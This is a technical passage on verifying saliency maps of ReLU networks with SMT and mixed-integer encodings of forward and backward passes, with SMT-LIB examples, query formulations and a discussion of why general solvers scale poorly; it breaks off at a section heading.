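The backward pass adds no Boolean variables, so there are still at most $2^n$ activation patterns. A query about the gradient can still be harder than one about labels alone, because a solver can sometimes determine the label without deciding every gate, while the gradient can depend on gates that hardly affect the logits. For example, a neuron whose weighted input is just above zero adds almost nothing to the logits, but its weights count in full in the gradient.

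Different classes have different starting weights, so a property that compares the saliency maps of several classes needs a backward pass for each. All ten MNIST classes would take 9,760 real variables. Some properties that involve several classes need only one pass. For the gradient of the difference between two logits, the pass can start from the difference of their weights. Jordan and Dimakis generalise this to any weighted combination of logits and let the solver choose the combination. One pass is also enough for the saliency map of the predicted class, if the starting weights depend on which logit is highest.

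### The example in SMT-LIB

SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, puts the operator before its arguments, so `(+ x1 x2)` means $x_1 + x_2$. The term `(ite c s t)` has the value `s` if `c` is true and `t` otherwise. Text after a semicolon is a comment. The original two-neuron example, with the gradient of logit A, looks like this:

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_LRA)

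(declare-const x1 Real)  (declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const z1 Real)  (declare-const z2 Real)
(declare-const h1 Real)  (declare-const h2 Real)
(declare-const d1 Bool)  (declare-const d2 Bool)
(declare-const A Real)   (declare-const B Real)
(declare-const v1 Real)  (declare-const v2 Real)
(declare-const g1 Real)  (declare-const g2 Real)

; permitted inputs
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x1) (<= x1 1.0)))
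(assert (and (<= 0.0 x2) (<= x2 1.0)))

; forward pass
(assert (= z1 (- x1 x2)))
(assert (= z2 (- (+ x1 x2) 1.0)))
(assert (= d1 (> z1 0.0)))
(assert (= d2 (> z2 0.0)))
(assert (= h1 (ite d1 z1 0.0)))
(assert (= h2 (ite d2 z2 0.0)))
(assert (= A (+ (* 2.0 h1) h2)))
(assert (= B 0.5))

; backward pass for logit A
(assert (= v1 (ite d1 2.0 0.0)))
(assert (= v2 (ite d2 1.0 0.0)))
(assert (= g1 (+ v1 v2)))
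(assert (= g2 (- v2 v1)))
```

QF_LRA stands for quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. "Quantifier-free" means that the formula contains no "for all" or "there exists", only variables whose values the solver must find. The line `(= d1 (> z1 0.0))` makes the gate true exactly when the weighted input is positive, and the `ite` terms then select the output and the derivative. Together they are equivalent to the two-case constraints. The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are missing because with one hidden layer they are the constants 2 and 1.

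A simple test of the encoding is to fix the input and compare the result with a gradient computed by hand:

```
(assert (= x1 0.6))
(assert (= x2 0.2))
(check-sat)
(get-value (A g1 g2))
```

The solver returns "sat", with A = 4/5 and the gradient (2, −2), which matches the table of four patterns in the previous section. Comparing the solver's gradients with those from the training software on a few hundred inputs of a real network is a good way to catch a transposed matrix or a wrong sign.

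The three-neuron network needs declarations for the new variables and the following lines, which replace those for `A`, `v1` and `v2`:

```
(assert (= z3 (- (+ (* 2.0 h1) h2) 0.5)))
(assert (= d3 (> z3 0.0)))
(assert (= h3 (ite d3 z3 0.0)))
(assert (= A (* 3.0 h3)))

(assert (= v3 (ite d3 3.0 0.0)))
(assert (= u1 (* 2.0 v3)))
(assert (= u2 v3))
(assert (= v1 (ite d1 u1 0.0)))
(assert (= v2 (ite d2 u2 0.0)))
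```

In the last two lines, `ite` chooses between a variable and zero, where the matrix formula would have multiplied two variables.

SMT solvers treat the constants as exact fractions. A weight stored as a 32-bit number is an exact fraction, so translating it loses nothing, but the formula leaves out the rounding that happens when the network runs. SMT-LIB's separate theory of floating-point arithmetic can represent this rounding, though Kolárik and colleagues point out that sound solving is much harder in that theory.

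### The mixed-integer version

The same constraints can also be given to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs). A MILP is a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, usually with a quantity to maximise or minimise. It has no "or", so the two cases of a ReLU must be written as inequalities that all hold at once. The standard way to do this is the big-M encoding, which disables an inequality by adding a constant large enough that the inequality always holds.

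The constants come from bounds on each neuron. If $z$ always lies between $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$, with $\underline{z} < 0 < \overline{z}$, and $\delta$ is 0 or 1, then Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the ReLU as

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \overline{z}\,\delta, \qquad h \le z - \underline{z}(1 - \delta).$$

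When $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth inequalities give $h = z$, and the first then requires $z \ge 0$. When $\delta = 0$, the first and third give $h = 0$, and the second requires $z \le 0$. For the first neuron of the example, $z_1$ lies between −1 and 1, so the last two inequalities are $h_1 \le \delta_1$ and $h_1 \le z_1 + 1 - \delta_1$.

Jordan and Dimakis extended this to the gradient. Their aim was to compute a network's local Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest rate at which the output can change relative to the input within a given set. For nearly all ReLU networks with a single output, it equals the largest size the gradient reaches in that set. They split backpropagation into steps and translate each step into linear constraints. An affine step multiplies by weights and adds a constant, a conditional step sets a gate from the sign of a weighted input, and a switch step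 multiplies a real number by a gate. If $u$ lies between $\underline{u}$ and $\overline{u}$, the switch $v = \delta u$ becomes

$$\underline{u}\,\delta \le v \le \overline{u}\,\delta, \qquad u - \overline{u}(1 - \delta) \le v \le u - \underline{u}(1 - \delta).$$

In the three-neuron network, $u_1$ is either 0 or 6, so these constraints reduce to $0 \le v_1 \le 6\delta_1$ and $u_1 - 6(1 - \delta_1) \le v_1 \le u_1$. When $\delta_1 = 1$, the second pair of inequalities gives $v_1 = u_1$. When $\delta_1 = 0$, the first pair gives $v_1 = 0$, which satisfies the second pair for either value of $u_1$.

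One of the two inequalities their appendix gives for the conditional step would force an inactive neuron's weighted input to be −1 or less. Liu and colleagues give a version that works, $\underline{z}(1 - \delta) \le z \le \overline{z}\,\delta$. If the program already contains the ReLU constraints above, they tie the gate to the sign of $z$ and no separate conditional step is necessary.

Jordan and Dimakis applied their method to a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Like the network that Liu and colleagues judged too large, it has three hidden layers of 20 neurons, with 8,000 paths through them. The method found the exact Lipschitz constant in 69 seconds on average. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Jordan and Dimakis allowed each pixel to vary by only 0.1, while Liu and colleagues wanted a guarantee over the whole input domain, and a smaller domain fixes more gates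 in advance. Still, the result shows that the number of paths does not have to determine the size of the problem.

A saliency query and a Lipschitz computation use the same forward and backward constraints and differ mainly in their goal. The Lipschitz program maximises the size of the gradient and needs further constraints to compute absolute values. For a saliency query, the solver looks for any solution that also satisfies the query's conditions on $g$ and the logits.

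#### Bounds

The mixed-integer version requires bounds on every $z$ and $u$, so the set of inputs has to be bounded. The SMT version doesn't need these bounds. A bound that is too small wrongly removes inputs from the search. In the three-neuron network, $z_3$ is 1.5 at the input (1, 0). If its upper bound were set to 1, the program would have no solution for this input, and an "infeasible" result would not apply to it.

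Bounds that are too large are safe but unhelpful. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute bounds, takes the worst case for each term separately. Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie between 0 and 1, it gives $z_3 = 2h_1 + h_2 - 0.5 \le 2.5$. The true maximum is 1.5, because $h_1$ reaches 1 only at $x_2 = 0$ and $h_2$ reaches 1 only at $x_2 = 1$. MILP solvers begin by letting each gate take any value from 0 to 1, and the looser the bounds, the less one can learn about the real network from such a relaxed solution. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic. Where a better bound could still help, they then use linear programming, which is slower but gives tighter bounds.

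Bounds can also remove gates. If $z$ can't be negative for any permitted input, the neuron is always active and $h = z$ replaces its constraints. If $z$ can't be positive, $h = 0$ replaces them. Only an unstable neuron, one that can be active or inactive over the permitted inputs, needs a gate variable. In the example, restricting the inputs to $x_1 \ge 0.6$ and $x_2 \le 0.5$ makes $z_1$ at least 0.1, so the first neuron is always active and $v_1 = u_1$ replaces the switch in the backward pass. An SMT encoding can use the same simplifications.

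#### Strict inequalities

The SMT encoding makes a neuron with $z = 0$ inactive, because $z > 0$ is a strict inequality. MILP solvers accept only $\le$, $\ge$ and $=$, so in the big-M version the gate can be 0 or 1 when $z = 0$. Jordan and Dimakis define it this way deliberately, because they want the gradients on both sides of a boundary to count. This encoding can produce a boundary witness whose saliency map the training software doesn't reproduce, so it is worth running the network on every witness. An "infeasible" result also holds for the strict encoding, because every solution of the strict encoding is a solution of the big-M version.

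Requiring $z \ge 0.0001$ for an active neuron would remove the ambiguity, but it would also exclude every input for which some neuron's weighted input lies between 0 and 0.0001. A proof would then not cover these inputs, which lie near the boundaries where saliency maps change.

### Which layers fit

A layer fits the encoding if it is linear or consists of a finite number of linear cases. Tjeng and colleagues count convolutions, average pooling and shortcut connections (which add an earlier layer's output to a later one) as linear layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales values during training, also fits because its scale and shift are constant once training ends. The backward pass through any of these layers multiplies by the transpose of the layer's matrix. Where a shortcut branches off, the derivatives from the shortcut and the main route are added.

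For leaky ReLUs, only the inactive case changes. If the slope for negative inputs is 0.01, it becomes $h = 0.01z$ in the forward pass and $v = 0.01u$ in the backward pass. *SART* (2026), which proposes a different encoding of ReLUs, covers all activation functions of the form $px + q|x| + r$ with constant coefficients. A leaky ReLU with slope $\alpha$ has $p = (1+\alpha)/2$, $q = (1-\alpha)/2$ and $r = 0$.

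A max-pooling unit that keeps the largest of four values needs four cases, one for each value that could be the largest. For this reason, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gives such a unit one phase per incoming edge. In each case, the output equals the selected value and is at least as large as the other three. In the backward pass, the selected value receives the whole derivative and the others receive 0. Rewriting the unit with ReLUs, as in the previous section, takes three gates and thus eight combinations for the same four cases. Ties need a rule that matches the software, just as $z = 0$ does for a ReLU. If bounds show that a value can never be the largest, the encoding can omit its case.

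Sigmoid, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU common in language models) cannot be encoded this way because they are not piecewise linear. *SART* does not fully support tanh because arithmetic with such functions is undecidable in general. Softmax inside a network, as in a transformer's attention layers, has the same problem, and attention also multiplies computed values by each other.

A sigmoid or softmax at the end of the network causes fewer problems. Leaving out the softmax does not change the predicted label, and a threshold on a sigmoid's output is equivalent to one on the logit, so a probability of at least 0.9 means a logit of at least about 2.2. *Collision-Resilient All-to-All Broadcast Scheduling in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) handles a reliability requirement on a network's output this way. This approach works for conditions on the output but not for saliency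 maps of probabilities, because the derivative of a probability varies even within a linear region.

Smooth activation functions inside the network have to be approximated. Liu and colleagues divide the input range of the activation function into intervals and bound its slope on each one. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at $z = 0$ and about 0.197 at $z = 1$, so between these points $v$ lies between $0.196u$ and $0.25u$ when $u$ is positive, and the limits swap when $u$ is negative. These bounds are linear constraints, with a separate case for each sign of $u$. Using more intervals makes the approximation closer but adds cases.

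The approximation allows every gradient the real network can have and some that it can't. If the forward constraints also allow every value the real network can compute, "unsat" is still a proof about the real network. A "sat" answer might come from a gradient that only the approximation allows, so the solver's candidate counts as a witness only if it passes a check on the real network.

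## Stating conditions on saliency and prediction

The forward and backward constraints have a solution for every permitted input, so a solver given only these constraints will always return "sat". To pose a query, one adds a condition on the gradient variables $g_1, \ldots, g_d$ and a condition on the logits, both of which must be in linear real arithmetic.

### Conditions on the saliency map

The table lists the basic conditions. The letters $t$ and $\varepsilon$ stand for positive constants, except in the ranking condition, where $t$ is a variable that the solver assigns. The reference map $r$ is a fixed list of numbers.

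| Condition | Linear form | Case splits |
|---|---|---|
| Input $i$ pushes the logit up | $g_i > 0$ | 0 |
| Pixel $i$ has saliency at most $t$ | $-t \le g_i \le t$ | 0 |
| Pixel $i$ has saliency at least $t$ | $g_i \ge t$ or $g_i \le -t$ | 1 |
| Every pixel in a set $S$ outranks every pixel outside it | for $i$ in $S$: $g_i > t$ or $g_i < -t$; for $j$ outside $S$: $-t \le g_j \le t$ | one per pixel in $S$ |
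| Largest-entry distance to $r$ is at most $\varepsilon$ | $-\varepsilon \le g_i - r_i \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$ | 0 |
| L1 distance to $r$ is at most $\varepsilon$ | $e_i \ge g_i - r_i$ and $e_i \ge r_i - g_i$ for every $i$; $e_1 + \cdots + e_d \le \varepsilon$ | 0 |

#### Signs

Sign conditions are useful even without a condition on the label. For example, to check the monotonicity property of Liu and colleagues, the solver looks for any input at which a certain derivative is negative. A manual check can easily miss a violation, as their example shows. They trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset of recidivism risk scores, and wanted its output never to fall as any of four features rose. Plots of the output against each feature at one data point showed no violation. But another input had a higher output, even though none of the four values was higher and everything else was the same.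 The plots missed this because they varied one feature at a time, while a query covers all combinations.

#### Absolute values

Most saliency maps show absolute values, which linear arithmetic has no symbol for. An upper limit on $|g_i|$ can be written as two inequalities that must both hold, but a lower limit requires at least one of two inequalities to hold. It therefore takes the solver more work to handle the condition that a pixel matters than the condition that it doesn't. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across three channels, so an upper limit requires six inequalities to hold and a lower limit requires at least one of six.

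Some conditions need the absolute value itself as a variable $a_i$:

$$(g_i \ge 0 \text{ and } a_i = g_i) \ \text{ or } \ (g_i < 0 \text{ and } a_i = -g_i)$$

The absolute value $|g_i| = 2\max(0, g_i) - g_i$ has the same two-case form as a ReLU. Jordan and Dimakis build absolute values from the same conditional and switch steps that they use for backpropagation.

These variables can express conditions that do not depend on the map's scale. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves every label unchanged but makes every derivative ten times larger, so a fixed threshold such as 0.5 means little by itself. A pixel's share of the total saliency is more meaningful. Computing a share requires division, but multiplying both sides of the condition by the total removes it, so "pixel $i$ has at least a tenth of the total saliency" becomes $a_i \ge 0.1(a_1 + \cdots + a_d)$.

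#### Rankings

A ranking also does not depend on scale. If $S$ contains 50 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, comparing each of them with every pixel outside $S$ would take 50 × 734 = 36,700 comparisons. The variable $t$ makes these unnecessary, because $S$ outranks the other pixels exactly when some value of $t$ separates the two groups. The pixels outside $S$ need only an upper limit, so the condition takes 50 case splits rather than 784.

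Requiring all 50 pixels to rank highest is strict. Ghorbani and colleagues compared saliency maps by counting how many of the most salient pixels the maps share, and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) also uses this kind of overlap. To express "at least 40 of the 50 most salient pixels lie in $S$", we add a Boolean variable for every pixel in the image. Each variable can be true only if $a_i \ge t$ and false only if $a_i \le t$. We then require exactly 50 of the variables to be true, at least 40 of them for pixels in $S$.

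#### Distances

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences from the reference map. Keeping it below $\varepsilon$ needs no case splits because $e_i$ can safely be larger than the true absolute difference, which only makes the total harder to keep below $\varepsilon$. If the distance must instead be greater than $\varepsilon$, oversized values would produce false solutions, so each pixel needs its exact absolute value and a case split.

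Since the gradient is constant in each linear region, its distance to $r$ changes in steps. In the example network with four patterns, the largest-entry distances from the map (3, −1) to the other three maps are 1, 2 and 3. Every $\varepsilon$ below 1 therefore selects the same inputs, and $\varepsilon = 1$ also selects the whole region with the map (2, −2).

All these conditions can also apply to a processed map if the processing is linear. For example, Munakata and colleagues allow a filter that replaces each pixel of the map with the average of a 3 × 3 block. A condition can also fix the gates directly, which makes the problem easier to solve because it removes cases. Le treated the activation pattern as an explanation and found that adding it to the usual robustness property let existing tools verify a larger region of the input space.

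### Conditions on the prediction

The network assigns label $\ell$ when logit $\ell$ is at least as large as every other logit:

$$S_\ell \ge S_j \quad \text{for every } j \ne \ell$$

With $k$ classes, this is $k - 1$ inequalities joined by "and". A query needs the negation, which is a disjunction:

$$S_j > S_\ell \quad \text{for at least one } j \ne \ell$$

An MNIST query therefore has nine alternatives. The solver can handle them in one formula or in nine separate queries, each with a single inequality, which can run in parallel. The property holds if all nine queries return "unsat" and fails if any returns "sat".

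Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that allowing "or" in a condition makes no fundamental difference, by reducing any quantifier-free linear condition on a network's inputs and outputs to the question of whether a single output can be at least zero. A saliency condition can't simply become extra layers in the network, though, because the gradient jumps and a ReLU network's output is continuous in its input.

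Under the definition above, a tie counts as label $\ell$. Software has to pick one of the tied classes, usually the one with the lowest index, so a tied input might get a different label. Replacing $>$ with $\ge$ in the negation treats every tie as a failure. The resulting proof is slightly stronger, and MILP solvers also require this form.

A constraint can also require a margin, as in $S_\ell \ge S_j + 2$. With two classes, this is equivalent to requiring a minimum probability. With more classes, a minimum probability has no exact linear form because the probability depends on a sum of exponentials, but a large enough margin over every other class still guarantees it. With ten classes, if logit $\ell$ exceeds each of the other nine by at least $\ln 81 \approx 4.4$, its probability is at least 0.9, though some inputs reach 0.9 with a smaller margin over some of the classes.

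### The saliency-robustness query

To refute the saliency-robustness property of Le and colleagues, an input in $X$ must meet the condition $C$ and get a label other than $\ell$. The query therefore keeps the saliency condition as it is and negates the prediction:

1. $x$ lies in $X$.
2. The forward constraints hold for $x$, the gates and the logits.
3. The backward constraints hold for the gates and $g$, starting from class $c$.
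4. $g$ meets $C$.
5. $S_j > S_\ell$ for at least one $j \ne \ell$.

Because the saliency condition isn't negated, the case splits in the table are the ones that the solver has to deal with.

A saliency condition must also specify the class $c$ whose map it describes. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) differentiates the output for the correct label, but a solver-generated input has no correct label. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the class that the network predicts, whose map users usually see. The simplest choice for a query is $c = \ell$. A witness then has the specified map for class $\ell$, but the network predicts some other class $j$, so software that displays the map of the predicted class would show the map for $j$ instead.

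To make a claim about the displayed map, one can run a separate query for each $j \ne \ell$. Each query searches for an input where logit $j$ is the highest and the gradient of logit $j$ meets $C$. This takes $k - 1$ backward passes in total, and the result can differ from the simpler query's answer, even for the example network.

### The example by hand

The example network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and logits $A = 2h_1 + h_2$ and $B = 0.5$. An example claim is that the network predicts class A whenever logit A is more sensitive to $x_1$ than to $x_2$. The saliency condition is $|g_1| > |g_2|$, and the negated prediction is $B > A$.

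The four patterns have the gradients (0, 0), (2, −2), (1, 1) and (3, −1). In the first three, the two absolute values are equal, so only the pattern (1, 1), with the gradient (3, −1), meets the condition. Both neurons are active there, and the query comes down to a few linear inequalities:

$$x_1 > x_2, \qquad x_1 + x_2 > 1, \qquad 3x_1 - x_2 - 1 < 0.5$$

The input (0.55, 0.5) satisfies all three. Its logit A is 1.65 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.15, which is below 0.5, so the network predicts class B. The query is therefore satisfiable, and the claim is false. The solutions fill a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.5), (0.625, 0.375) and (0.75, 0.75), which covers an eighth of the area where the saliency condition holds.

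All the witnesses have a fairly small $x_1$, so the claim may hold for inputs where $x_1$ is large. Add $x_1 \ge 0.9$ to the permitted inputs. Since $x_2 < x_1$,

$$A = 3x_1 - x_2 - 1 > 2x_1 - 1 \ge 0.8.$$

Logit A now always exceeds 0.5, so the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the restricted claim. The solver would also return "unsat" if no permitted input had such a map, but (0.95, 0.5) has one. The calculation also shows that the claim holds for $x_1 \ge 0.75$ and fails for any lower limit. With the limit at 0.75, the proof covers three quarters of the area where the saliency condition holds.

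To check this with a solver, append the following to the SMT-LIB script for the two-neuron example, without the lines that fixed the input:

```
; saliency condition: |g1| > |g2|
(declare-const a1 Real)  (declare-const a2 Real)
(assert (= a1 (ite (>= g1 0.0) g1 (- g1))))
(assert (= a2 (ite (>= g2 0.0) g2 (- g2))))
(assert (> a1 a2))

; the label is not A
(assert (> B A))
(check-sat)
(get-value (x1 x2 A B g1 g2))

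; the restricted claim
(assert (>= x1 0.9))
(check-sat)
```

The first `check-sat` returns "sat" and the second "unsat". The solver may report a different point of the triangle as its witness, but the gradient is always (3, −1).

The outcome changes if the condition refers to the predicted class's map. The gradient of logit B is always (0, 0), so any input labelled B has a blank map, which doesn't meet $|g_1| > |g_2|$. The claim is then true on the whole square, with no restriction on $x_1$. At (0.55, 0.5), a user would see the blank map. A published proof of saliency-robustness should therefore state which class's gradient it describes.

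### Fixing an image instead

A more familiar question is whether the saliency map of a given image is stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations. The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues showed that networks can violate this badly.

For a fixed image $x^0$, ordinary backpropagation gives the map $r = G_c(x^0)$ in advance, so $r$ is a constant in the query. The solver then looks for an $x$ that meets these conditions:

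1. $-\rho \le x_i - x^0_i \le \rho$ for every pixel, where $\rho$ is the size of the neighbourhood.
2. The distance from $g$ to $r$ is greater than $\varepsilon$.
3. If the label should stay the same, $S_\ell \ge S_j$ for every $j \ne \ell$, where $\ell$ is the label of $x^0$.

The claim here is about the saliency map, so the query negates the saliency condition and leaves the prediction condition as a conjunction. With the largest-entry distance, the negated condition is a disjunction of $2d$ inequalities, or 1,568 for an MNIST image. With the L1 distance, it needs a case split for every pixel.

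In the example network, the point $x^0 = (0.55, 0.5)$ has the map (3, −1) and label B. With $\rho = 0.06$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the query is satisfiable because the map at (0.5, 0.52) is (1, 1) and the label is still B. Around (0.9, 0.5), a neighbourhood of $\rho = 0.1$ lies inside a single linear region, since $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.2 and $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 1.2 throughout it. The map therefore can't change, and the query is unsatisfiable for every $\varepsilon$.

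A saliency-robustness proof isn't limited to the neighbourhood of one image, but it doesn't guarantee that the maps are stable. The claim about $|g_1| > |g_2|$ holds with $x_1 \ge 0.9$, yet the map is (3, −1) at (0.95, 0.94) and (1, 1) at (0.95, 0.96). Getting both guarantees requires running both queries.

The neighbourhood query is usually easier to solve, because a small neighbourhood leaves fewer gates undecided. Liu and colleagues similarly consider monotonicity harder to verify than robustness, because it concerns the whole input domain. One could also fix neither input and ask whether every two inputs within $\rho$ of each other have similar maps, but that takes two copies of the network in one formula and twice as many gates. Attention robustness, which Munakata and colleagues verify, keeps the original image fixed but replaces the pixel-by-pixel neighbourhood with transformations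 such as brightness changes or translation.

### Which saliency measures don't fit

Whether a saliency measure fits the encoding depends on its arithmetic and has little to do with its quality. Guided backpropagation, which did badly in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, is easy to encode, with $v = u$ if the gate is true and $u > 0$, and $v = 0$ otherwise. Several measures that are more useful are harder to encode because they contain products, exponentials or integrals.

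#### L2 distance

The L2 distance condition is

$$(g_1 - r_1)^2 + \cdots + (g_d - r_d)^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

This distance squares variables, so it isn't linear. Munakata and colleagues can use it because they examine one linear region at a time, where the gradient is a known constant.

When the pattern is unknown, a linear approximation may be good enough. Every map within L2 distance $\varepsilon$ of $r$ is also within largest-entry distance $\varepsilon$ and within L1 distance $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$, which is $28\varepsilon$ for MNIST. If all inputs whose maps meet these two linear conditions get label $\ell$, so do all inputs whose maps are within L2 distance $\varepsilon$ of $r$. A "sat" answer needs checking, since the witness's map may lie outside the L2 distance.

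An exact encoding is also possible, but it requires a larger formula. The gradient depends only on the gates, so its squared length does too. In the example network, the squared length is $8\delta_1 + 2\delta_2$, which gives $3^2 + (-1)^2 = 10$ when both neurons are active. In a deeper network, the backward pass can carry the products $u_a u_b$ for each pair of neurons in a layer instead of the single values. A product keeps its value if both gates are true and becomes 0 otherwise, and the step to the next layer down is linear in these products. The rest of the distance, $-2(r_1 g_1 + \cdots + r_d g_d)$ plus a constant, is already linear. The formula grows with the square of the layer's width, and a layer of 48 neurons has 1,176 different products.

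#### Input times gradient

Some maps multiply each derivative by the input value, so a black pixel with value 0 gets no saliency. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lists this among the standard methods. The product $x_i g_i$ has two variables, but once the pattern is fixed, $g_i$ is a number and the product is linear in $x_i$. At the pattern (1, 0), for instance, the map is $(2x_1, -2x_2)$, which varies within the region.

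For a single pixel, starting the backward pass from $w_c x_i$ instead of $w_c$ avoids multiplying $x_i$ by $g_i$. The weights are constants, so the starting values are linear in $x_i$, and each gate still selects either a value or 0. The result at pixel $i$ is $x_i g_i$. Each pixel needs its own pass, so covering all 784 pixels for a network with 96 hidden neurons adds about 150,000 real variables, although all the passes share the same 96 gates.

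#### Gradients of softmax probabilities

With two classes, the gradient of a softmax probability is again $p_A(1 - p_A)(G_A - G_B)$. The factor $p_A(1 - p_A)$ is positive and the same for every pixel, so it doesn't affect signs or rankings, and conditions on signs or rankings can use $G_A - G_B$ instead. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues can check monotonicity in a two-class network with a logistic output from the signs of the linear coefficients in each region. Conditions on thresholds or distances, however, still depend on the factor.

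With more classes, even signs and rankings cause trouble. The gradient is then

$$p_c\,\Big(G_c - \sum_j p_j G_j\Big),$$

and the probabilities $p_j$ mix the maps of all the classes in proportions that change from input to input. An entry can therefore change sign within a region. Maps made from the gradient of the training loss have the same difficulty. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* splits that gradient into the negative of the vanilla gradient and a second term with information about other labels. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the second term is the sum in the formula above.

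A more powerful solver doesn't fully solve this. Arithmetic with products of real variables is decidable, but exponentials are harder. In the 1950s, Tarski asked whether an algorithm could decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Isac and colleagues show that verifying networks with sigmoid or tanh activations is equivalent to this problem, which was still open when they wrote. They note that no such algorithm exists once the sine function is included. *Verisig* (2018), a paper on verifying controllers with sigmoid networks, points out that the verification problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. It is also decidable if every constraint may be off by a small tolerance, which would be acceptable for most saliency conditions.

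#### Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient along the line from a baseline input to the real one by the difference between the two inputs. The line can cross many regions. In the example network, with the baseline (0, 0), the line to (0.9, 0.3) has the gradient (2, −2) for the first five sixths of its length and (3, −1) for the rest. For a general input in the region where both neurons are active, the switch happens at the fraction $1/(x_1 + x_2)$ of the way, and the attribution of $x_1$ is

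$$x_1\left(3 - \frac{1}{x_1 + x_2}\right).$$

This isn't linear even though the patterns along the line are known.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input, as *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) explains. The ideal average over all possible noise weights each linear region's gradient by the probability that the noisy input lands in that region. With the usual Gaussian noise, these probabilities are integrals that have no linear form.

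Software approximates integrated gradients and SmoothGrad with a finite number of gradients. These approximations fit linear arithmetic if the points along the line or the noise samples are fixed in advance, because each gradient is then taken at an input that is linear in $x$. The encoding needs one copy of the network per gradient, and integrated gradients also needs the separate pass per pixel to multiply by the input. With 50 gradients, the encoding of a 96-neuron network has 4,800 gates instead of 96. The proof also applies only to the fixed points or samples, and SmoothGrad normally draws new noise each time. Munakata and colleagues left both methods to future work. Levine and colleagues obtain guarantees for a version of SmoothGrad by randomized smoothing, which uses the statistics of many noisy samples and doesn't require encoding the network.

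## Why general SMT solvers do not scale

The encoding keeps the formula short, but solving it can still take a long time, because each extra gate can double the number of combinations the solver may have to check. Z3 and cvc5 are general-purpose solvers with no special treatment for neural networks. In published tests, solvers of this kind usually stop returning answers once a network has between a few dozen and a few hundred ReLUs.

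### How the solver searches

An SMT solver for linear real arithmetic combines a SAT engine with a theory solver. The SAT engine treats each inequality, such as $z_1 > 0$, as a Boolean variable with no arithmetic meaning, and looks for truth values that satisfy the formula's logical structure of "and", "or" and "not". The theory solver checks whether any real numbers satisfy all the inequalities that the SAT engine has chosen. Researchers call this design DPLL(T), where T stands for "theory".

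For linear arithmetic, the theory solver is usually simplex, an algorithm from linear programming. It keeps a table of equations that express some variables in terms of the others, with a tentative value and limits for each variable. When a variable's value lies outside its limits, simplex corrects it by swapping that variable with another in its equation that can still change in the needed direction within its own limits. This swap is called a pivot. If the equation has no such variable, the constraints contradict each other because the limits on the variables in that equation cannot all hold.

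Take the example network with two neurons and the claim that every input with $g_1 \le 0.5$ gets class B. The solver searches for an input with $g_1 \le 0.5$ and $A > 0.5$. The search could go like this:

1. The SAT engine makes $\delta_1$ true, so $v_1 = 2$. Simplex finds no contradiction yet. While $\delta_2$ is open, nothing restricts $v_2$, and $v_2 = -2$ would make $g_1$ equal to 0.
2. The SAT engine makes $\delta_2$ true, so $v_2 = 1$ and $g_1 = 3$, which is above the limit. Both gates contributed to the conflict, so the solver adds the clause "not $\delta_1$ or not $\delta_2$" to the formula.
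3. Since $\delta_1$ is still true, the new clause makes $\delta_2$ false. Now $g_1 = 2$, which is still too large, and the solver adds "not $\delta_1$ or $\delta_2$". Together, the two clauses imply that $\delta_1$ is false.
4. The SAT engine tries $\delta_2$ true again, this time with $\delta_1$ false. This gives $g_1 = 1$, another conflict, so $\delta_2$ must be false too.
5. With both gates false, $g_1 = 0$ meets the saliency condition, but $A = 0$ is not above 0.5. No choices remain, and the solver returns "unsat".

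Adding a clause after each conflict is called conflict-driven clause learning. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls it a key idea in modern SAT and SMT solvers, because it rules out whole sets of assignments at once. A learned clause applies for the rest of the search. The solver can also use the reason for a conflict to decide how far to backtrack. In an example from *Reluplex*, a solver has made eight nested case splits when it finds a contradiction that stems from the fifth, so it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth together.

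In this example, the solver had to visit all four patterns. One extra constraint, that $v_2$ lies between 0 and 1, would have shortened the search. With $\delta_1$ true, $g_1$ would then be at least 2 whatever the value of $\delta_2$, so the first decision would cause a conflict and exclude two patterns. Some solvers add simple bounds like this during preprocessing, but useful bounds are harder to find in a deep network.

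### Where the time goes

#### Late conflicts

A network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of gates. No solver could try them one by one, so the length of a proof depends on how many combinations each conflict excludes. A conflict that involves $k$ gates excludes one in $2^k$ combinations. If every conflict involves at least 30 gates, and the solver branches only on gates, a proof needs at least $2^{30}$ conflicts, more than a billion. If each conflict involves only five gates, a few dozen may be enough.

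Conflicts tend to involve many gates because a ReLU barely constrains its output until its gate is decided. The forward-pass constraint is an "or" of two cases, and simplex can't use either case until the SAT engine picks one. Even the inequalities $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$, which hold in both cases, are missing from the simplex tableau unless the encoding or the preprocessing adds them. A neuron in the third layer then receives a sum of almost unrestricted values, so the solver often has to fix most of the gates in the first two layers before it can conclude anything about the third.

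The big-M encoding is better in this respect, because its inequalities restrict $h$ even while the gate is undecided.

#### Proofs take longer than witnesses

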